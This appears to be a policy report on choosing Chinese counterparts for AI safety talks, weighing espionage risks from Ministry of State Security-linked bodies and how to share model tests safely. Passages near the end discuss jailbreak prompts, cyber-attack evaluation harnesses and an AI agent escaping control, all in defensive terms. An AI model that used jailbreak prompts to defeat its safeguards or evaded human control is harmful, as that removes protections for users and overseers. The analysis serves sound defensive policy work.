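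Limits on topics work less well. In 2010 Washington decided to give China a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy only through official talks. The Chinese declined, and Santoro and Gromoll assume they were confident of getting the information elsewhere. Holding back unclassified material, unlike keeping secrets, mostly hurts the side that wanted to explain it. The dialogue's organisers relied more on reminding participants at the start of each round that everyone spoke in a private capacity and that nobody should quote a speaker by name.

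People with security clearances have stricter reporting duties. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, an American rule in force since 2017, they must report private foreign trips in advance, as well as any unofficial contact with someone they know or suspect works for foreign intelligence. A cleared American who has dinner with a CICIR researcher may therefore have to report it, even if they talked only about trade.

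Most of Hoover's interviewees let Chinese hosts pay for their travel and meetings in Beijing, while a few always refused. Such payments are normal in academia, but a think tank benefits from having a policy on them before it receives an offer.

The approach that matters most may come after the dialogue. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, describes the usual sequence. A supposed consultancy advertises for analysts, or contacts one, and asks for a trial report on, for example, China's relations with its neighbours. It pays from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. It then says that the client needs information that is less public, and at some point moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Mallory's handlers followed much the same sequence in 2017. The agencies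 name academics and think-tank staff among the targets, and ask anyone who recognises these steps to tell their employer's security office.

### What governments advised from 2023 to 2026

Western security services became more explicit about Chinese institutions in these years, though they mostly advised caution and did not tell people to refuse contact. Germany went furthest in naming a body that many politicians considered an ordinary partner. The Party's International Department maintains relations with foreign parties and also describes itself as a research institution. The Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz's *Das IDCPC als Teil von Chinas Nachrichtendienstapparat* (2023) concludes that the department acts in practice like an intelligence service. Its staff write regular reports and draw information from German contacts in conversation. Some hold cover posts elsewhere in the government,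 and they occasionally work covertly.

The German agency's reasoning matters for think tanks because it looked at what the department's staff do rather than at the department's formal status. German law punishes people who work for a foreign intelligence service, which legal commentaries usually define as a permanent state body that collects information on other countries, partly by secret means. The agency noted that courts had accepted its functional approach in cases about weapons proliferation and state terrorism. If a court extended that approach, a German who regularly supplied the department with political information could face prosecution even though the department is not formally a spy agency. The agency therefore told politicians and officials to show particular caution and restraint, and to avoid anything that the espionage law might cover. The American delegation that met a deputy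 head of the same department in October 2025 evidently saw it as a normal diplomatic contact.

German advice to universities focuses more on technology than on dialogue. The Verfassungsschutz's *Spionage in Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2025) recommends confidentiality agreements and background checks on foreign researchers, with attention to military links, and suggests following guests' careers after they leave. Host institutions could use the same checks before inviting a Chinese expert to a dialogue, although published biographies often omit the relevant post.

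British advice has combined warnings with encouragement to cooperate. The UK government's *MI5 issues guidance on countering espionage and interference* told people in political life that hostile approaches can look like legitimate engagement. In November 2025 MI5 named two online recruiters who it said were working for the MSS, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that others had targeted economists and think-tank consultants (Associated Press 2025). The same month the government announced a policy of scientific cooperation with China in fields such as climate, health and agriculture. Three months later MI5 reportedly gathered more than 70 university heads to warn them about hostile states, according to RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*

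When the Five Eyes bulletin appeared, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that Britain would keep engaging with China where both sides benefited while strengthening its defences. He cited £3 million over three years to help universities counter foreign interference and pointed job-seekers to separate guidance called "Applicant Beware".

American advice strikes a similar balance. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence, lists elicitation among the methods adversaries use on universities, and recommends openness as well as security. OSAC, a State Department body that advises American organisations abroad, repeats the department's view that visitors to China should weigh the risk for themselves. OSAC singles out dual citizens of China and the United States.

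Much of this advice concerns strangers, job offers and laboratories. It is less useful to a scholar invited by CICIR, whose tie to the MSS is known and whose researchers have no need to pose as consultants. Officials have also had to decide on such contacts without a clear rule. Guido Fawkes, a partisan British political website, reported, citing a freedom-of-information request, that the Foreign Office had held at least four meetings with Grandview.

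## Choosing Chinese counterparts on AI safety

Western officials and researchers can mostly discuss AI safety with China without dealing with an institute that belongs to an intelligence service. The Chinese bodies that test AI models and write standards for them usually answer to a civilian ministry, a city government or a university. The MSS still affects the choice of counterpart because it runs a centre that tests software for security flaws, work that overlaps with testing whether an AI model can carry out cyber attacks. Its research bureau, CICIR, also publishes on AI risk and has a way to reach China's leaders.

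### Who owns the Chinese AI bodies

China divides AI policy among several agencies. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, sorts them by what they do in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, writes and enforces the binding rules on AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries, although the government has never announced that role. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does much of the technical work behind the rules. Sheehan mentions the Ministry of State Security in only one clause, which describes it as "involved in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities".

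He does not name the MSS unit, but the most likely candidate is the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), which tests the security of IT products and runs a national database of software flaws. Recorded Future, an American security company, concluded in 2017 that the centre was part of the MSS. It compared when the Chinese database and its American equivalent published the same flaws, and found that the Chinese one was usually quicker but much slower with some flaws that hackers linked to China were using. Recorded Future inferred that the ministry had first considered whether its own hackers could use them. The delays are only circumstantial evidence of that, but in 2018 the company reported that the database had changed the dates on many of the late entries, which is harder to explain innocently.

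An AI model that is good at finding software flaws would produce the same information that CNITSEC collects, which makes the centre a natural tester of such models but a risky partner for exchanging tests.

In the table below, "none known" means that there is no publicly known tie to an intelligence service. It does not rule one out.

| Body | Owner or parent | Work related to AI safety | Documented security tie |
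|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Not formally part of the government, reportedly under the NDRC | China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | None known |
| Shanghai AI Lab, a CnAISDA member | State-backed | Runs the OpenCompass testing platform | None known |
| CAICT, a CnAISDA member | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs the Fangsheng testing platform | None known |
| TC260 | National standards body, under the CAC | Standards for testing AI models | None known for the committee, whose members come from other bodies |
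| CNCERT | CAC | Coordinates the response to cyber incidents | Reportedly shares flaw reports with partners tied to the MSS |
| CISS | Tsinghua University | Unofficial talks on AI with Americans | None known |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University | Policy research and international forums | None known |
| CICIR | MSS | Essays and reports on AI risk | Unit of the MSS |
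| CNITSEC | MSS | Tests software for security flaws | Unit of the MSS |

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was created partly because of foreign pressure. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI systems. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need such an institute even to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it, and the government chose an association of existing organisations, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in 2025. Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC. He doubts that it has any power beyond what its members already had, so a foreign visitor who wants to discuss testing probably gains more by asking to meet the member that does the tests.

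The two sources on TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, disagree about who owns it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, places it within China's official national standards body, while Sheehan places it under the CAC. Both may be right, since a Chinese body can formally belong to one organisation and take direction from another. Because a standards committee's members work elsewhere, the membership of the working group is a better guide than the committee's ownership to who reads its papers. For AI safety, the relevant group is the new Working Group 9, which Sheehan expects to become a key part of how the Party and state deal with risks from the most advanced models.

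CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, is a civilian body that Americans already know from the CSIS–CICIR cyber dialogue. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report newly discovered software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) traces how these reports pass from the ministry's database to CNCERT, which shares them with technical partners that include an MSS office. Checking who owns CNCERT would not reveal this tie, but an American who told CNCERT about an unrepaired flaw might also be telling the MSS.

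### The recommendations of 2024

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, written when China had no AI safety institute, looks for Chinese organisations that already did the work of the American and British institutes. It draws on English-language reporting on Chinese AI governance, Mandarin searches on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, and searches of Chinese government documents for the same terms.

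To qualify as a counterpart, an organisation had to do at least one of the core jobs of an AI safety institute, which are technical research (including tests), standards and cooperation. It also had to be part of the government or closely linked to it, because such bodies were more likely to influence policy and were a more natural match for a foreign government institute. This requirement excluded most university and company research groups.

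The report recommended CAICT for evaluations, TC260 for standards, and Shanghai AI Lab for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. It also recommended Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for international cooperation. The academy is a state-backed laboratory that helps run a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. According to an August 2025 note on the report's summary page, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, most of CnAISDA's members were among the bodies the report had described.

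Peng Cheng Lab supplies computing power and has helped train advanced Chinese models. The report considered it less suitable as a counterpart because of its close links to the Chinese military, although it had researchers working on AI safety and a director who spoke openly about severe risks. The report called the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) an undesirable counterpart because of its central role in censorship, especially where an exchange might spread technology with military uses. But it noted that the CAC would probably be the body to block a dangerous model in China, because companies need its review before they can offer generative AI to the public.

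Neither condition concerns intelligence services. An MSS testing centre that began publishing safety evaluations of AI models could have met both, since it does technical tests and belongs to the government. The researchers did weigh military links when they assessed each body, and wrote that their list was not a blanket approval of cooperation. Anyone using the same method today could add a third condition, that no part of an intelligence service owns the body or regularly receives its technical data.

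The report also describes what Chinese institutes mean by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CAICT's platform tests a model's answers for gender bias and violence, and also for "public order and morality". A platform run by the Beijing academy checks whether a model slanders the Communist Party, helps with cyber attacks or reveals private information. If a Western institute agreed to "exchange safety tests" without specifying which ones, it could end up helping to improve censorship.

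Some of this has changed since 2024. That year TC260 published guidance encouraging companies to consider long-term risks such as deception by AI systems, but the draft national standard that followed omitted those risks. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT published a second version of their AI safety framework, which Sheehan says focuses significantly on extreme risks such as loss of human control. He says the CAC is broadening its attention from political content to AI-enabled cyber attacks, psychological harm and risks from AI agents. He now considers the CAC and its subordinate bodies the best counterpart on mandatory testing.

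Sheehan's recommendation does not contradict the 2024 report's advice on the CAC, because the two were meant for different audiences. The 2024 report's advice was for technical institutes, which might hand over something a censor could use. Sheehan was advising the American government on official talks, where the regulator's power to stop a model is the reason for meeting it. His recommendation would not be a good reason for a university laboratory to send the CAC its software.

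### Access and power

Sheehan found that, throughout the system, the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. The CAC, for example, is the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping used to chair and that Cai Qi, his chief of staff, now chairs. But as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. China set up CnAISDA partly to meet foreigners, but its authority is doubtful.

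Sheehan therefore matches counterparts to topics. He considers the science ministry suited to talks about where the technology is heading, the industry ministry to industrial standards, and the Foreign Ministry to international governance. For a broad conversation he prefers the NDRC, partly because of its ties to He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with Washington. Sheehan calls parts of his analysis informed speculation, since outsiders can see little of the rivalries between agencies, and he notes that China will choose its own delegation.

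CICIR is unusual because it has both decades of experience talking to foreigners and readers among China's top leaders. This probably explains much of its appeal to Western organisers, who otherwise have to choose between professors who talk easily with foreigners and officials who say little. But CICIR cannot approve a model, write a testing standard or promise that a company will follow one, so its advantage is limited to talks about what China's leaders think and intend.

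### Talks about intentions

Chinese experts published a good deal on AI around President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Their texts allow a rough comparison between CICIR and the universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, summarised several of these texts in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

In an essay of 13 May, CICIR called for "constructive strategic stability" between China and the United States and included AI among the areas that needed it. It cited the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries, and used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI was advancing. It warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules.

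Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises that China and the United States could run jointly or in parallel, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted other nuclear powers to join the existing understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons, and wanted to add detailed procedures for assessing risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that Washington had defined alone.

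A foreigner looking for a practical agenda would have learned more from the universities than from CICIR's essay. The essay is more useful as a sign that an MSS bureau was willing to tell the public that loss of control is a serious danger. It is weak evidence of what CICIR writes in its internal reports, because it appeared on the day Trump's visit began, when Beijing had strong reasons to sound constructive.

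CICIR might add more in a closed meeting. Suppose a Western participant wants to know whether Beijing would tell Washington about an accident at a state-owned AI company. A Tsinghua professor can explain the arguments for and against, while a CICIR researcher may know how officials reacted when someone raised the idea. She can ask both of them, as well as someone from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which coordinates the ministry's AI policy. If their answers differ, she has learned something about an internal disagreement. If they agree, all three may be following the same instruction, as the earlier calculation of repeated assurances showed.

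The foreign side loses little from such a conversation if its participants expect their views to reach the MSS, and reaching it may even be one of their aims.

The main unofficial channel on AI is a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security that CISS and the Brookings Institution have run for years. It does not depend on CICIR. The dialogue had reached its tenth round by mid-2024, according to sources listed in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, and the 2025 Dubai meeting was the thirteenth of CISS's AI talks with Americans. In 2020, Fu Ying, CISS's founding head, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, published a joint essay on how China and the United States could reduce the risks from AI.

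The Tsinghua talks also give Americans access to influential people in Chinese AI policy. CISS shares many staff with the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue Lan, who leads the institute, plays a significant part in AI policy both through his own standing and through CnAISDA. Fu Ying is the institute's honorary chair. An American who attends the Brookings dialogue can therefore reach the circle around CnAISDA without going through an intelligence service. The disadvantage is that a small group of hosts, including Fu, has a large say in which Americans take part.

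A neutral organiser can reduce that problem. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organisation, brought together Chinese, American and other experts over two years to draft its *Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence in Military Systems* (2021). Such an organiser can choose the venue and propose participants from both sides, but it cannot tell whether a Chinese delegate will report to the MSS afterwards. The code is also not binding on any military, because private experts drafted it.

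### Tests, attack prompts and access to models

Technical exchanges carry a different kind of risk because the recipient can use the material itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) notes that the danger depends on the area of research. It assesses how far cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols (agreed procedures) may be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate.

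Both findings fit what the two governments say they want. In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Best practices" could mean anything from a list of headings to the test software.

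An American testing institute might propose giving Shanghai AI Lab its test of whether a model can break into a computer network without human help. The lab is a reasonable partner because it runs a widely used testing platform, has published a benchmark that covers help with cyber weapons, and has no known tie to an intelligence service.

The first step is to work out who might receive the test after the lab. The lab belongs to CnAISDA, so other members could ask for the test. Parts of it might go into a draft TC260 standard, which people from many organisations would read. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so the MSS could also ask for a copy. Choosing a civilian partner still helps, because the MSS would have to know the test existed and think it worth requesting. But the American institute should send only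 what it could accept CNITSEC having.

Next it has to establish what each part of the test reveals, since some parts of a cyber test are harmless and others are close to being weapons.

| Part of the test | What the recipient gains | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories and the score that causes concern | A view of what the sender is worried about | Share as it is |
| Rules on attempts, time and permitted tools | The means to run a comparable test | Share as it is |
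| Practice networks that contain flaws | Exercises that could also train hackers or models | Use public exercises built on old, repaired flaws |
| Software that lets the model run commands and try again | A large part of a working attack tool | Describe it in general terms and keep the code |
| Records of successful attacks | Detailed methods, and data for training another model | Share totals and common causes of failure |
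| Scores of unreleased models | A measure of the sender's lead | Share scores of models that are already public |

The rules of the test may be the most valuable part to agree on. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but one who allows ten has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. The two institutes could therefore report opposite conclusions about the same model, and each government could suspect the other of lying. Agreeing to count attempts in the same way would prevent this without teaching anyone how to attack a network.

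The safer version of the exchange would begin with a written protocol. Both institutes would then test the same publicly available model on the same public exercises, each with its own software, and compare the results. If the Americans solved 20 of 50 exercises and the Chinese 12, they could discuss whether time limits or the number of attempts explained the gap. Any remaining gap would suggest that one side's software gets more out of a model, but this would reveal much less than handing over the software.

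This version does not cover the unreleased models that both sides worry about most. For those, each government would have to rely on the other's report of its own tests. The verification research that Bucknall and colleagues favour is meant for this kind of problem.

Biological tests need stricter limits than cyber tests. A cyber exercise becomes less dangerous once administrators repair the network flaw it uses, but a method for making a pathogen more harmful remains dangerous. Even the test questions can reveal which steps experts consider hardest. Institutes should keep the questions and the model's answers within their own countries, but they could still compare how they recruit expert graders, how they measure the performance of people without AI help, and which broad stages of weapon development they cover.

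A partner's intelligence tie probably matters less in biology than in cyber security. The greater danger in biology is that material leaks from the partner to a terrorist or criminal, which neither government wants. According to Concordia AI, Bessent said in May that the AI talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. A partner's ability to keep biological material secret therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the partner's ownership.

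Attack prompts are texts that make a model ignore its safeguards. A prompt that works can help a developer repair the model, but anyone else who receives it can misuse the model. It is sensible to tell the affected developer first, wait for the repair, and then share the prompt or the general technique with foreign institutes. This does not work well when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because users keep their own copies, which the developer cannot repair. Many leading Chinese models have published weights, so an American institute that finds an attack on one should be as careful with it as with a flaw in widely used software.

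The same difference makes an exchange of access to models lopsided. American institutes can download and test many Chinese models without permission, while Chinese institutes would need permission to test the strongest American ones in depth. A tester may use the public service, use a version with some safeguards switched off, or receive the weights. The second option would give a hostile tester a more capable assistant for attacks, and the third would hand over the model itself. It would be safer for each developer to run the other country's test on its own model and report the result, though each side would again have to trust the other's report.

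In any case, Washington has shown little sign that it would offer deep access. Ten days after his speech on testing, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyber attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

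### Whether to include a body tied to the MSS

One reason to include a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the ministry's own work. If the MSS has a part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, as Sheehan writes, talks about AI and cyber attacks that exclude it may miss the Chinese officials who understand the subject best. Even if excluded, the ministry could still learn what was said, since other participants can report to it. CICIR's tie is also well known, so participants can allow for it more easily than for an undisclosed tie at a body such as Grandview.

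Incident communication is another argument for including think tanks with ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Xiao Qian warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American power company found an AI agent in its network and traced it to China, a Chinese diplomat might not know whether it belonged to a criminal, a careless company or the MSS. The ministry would at least know whether the agent was its own.

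But it would have little reason to give a truthful answer. The MSS would deny responsibility whether or not the attack was its own, so the Americans would learn almost nothing from a denial. A warning that the ministry volunteered would be much more informative. If it told Washington, before any American had noticed, that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese system, it would be admitting something embarrassing that it is hard to see a reason to invent. An MSS-linked body is therefore more useful for sending warnings than for answering accusations.

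The case against choosing a counterpart tied to the Ministry of State Security is strongest for technical work. American prosecutors have linked hackers to the ministry, and its testing centre has an interest in unpatched flaws. Better ways to measure a model's ability to attack networks could also help the ministry choose or train a model for such attacks. A civilian partner might pass on the same material, but giving it directly to the ministry removes even the small protection of a second step.

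If MSS researchers make other Chinese participants more guarded, technical exchanges would suffer most, because they depend on people admitting failures. An engineer from Shanghai AI Lab who would tell a colleague that a Chinese model had failed a safety test might not say so in front of someone from the ministry that investigates leaks.

CICIR should be acceptable in talks about intentions, crisis behaviour and military AI, if the organisers tell every participant that it belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and also invite Chinese experts from elsewhere. Western institutes should not give CNITSEC or any other MSS unit test software, attack prompts or access to models. If the MSS became China's official tester of advanced models for cyber risks, refusing all technical contact would be harder to defend, because the civilian institutes would no longer be doing that work. The two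 sides could then discuss testing rules and which scores cause concern, without sharing tools.

For an incident channel, the United States can ask China to name a civilian office that can be reached at any hour and let that office consult the MSS. It does not need to choose an MSS body as its counterpart.

### The official dialogue

The first official talks on AI took place in May 2024. According to Sheehan, the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, with delegates from the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The published list does not include the MSS. But the commission succeeded the foreign affairs leading group, which Shambaugh described as CICIR's main customer, so the delegation included readers of CICIR's work even if no CICIR researchers attended. Later that year the two countries agreed on the importance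 of human control over nuclear weapons, and official talks on AI risk then stopped for two years.

During Trump's visit in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said it could begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the latest round of trade consultations in the United States. He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Sheehan had thought this pairing the most logical.

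Using the trade channel brings a powerful Chinese official into the talks, but neither chairman is an AI specialist. It may also tie the talks to tariffs and chips. If either government suspended the consultations over a trade dispute, the AI dialogue might stop too, as the official cyber talks did in 2014.

When Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council promised it "in" November.

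Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. For now it rests on the account of Bessent, who called it one of the main achievements of the trip. Chinese participants in the Tsinghua or CICIR dialogues could help show whether Beijing understands the agreement in the same way, for instance by explaining what counts as a major operation.

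American intentions are not much clearer. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, but VOA quotes him as opposing anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Chinese experts in unofficial talks with Americans presumably have to interpret these statements too, and will include their interpretations in their own reports.

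The next round was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they do, the trade officials who opened the dialogue will need help from the bodies that write and apply the tests. On the Chinese side these are mainly the CAC, TC260 and CAICT, which have far less experience talking to Americans than CICIR does.
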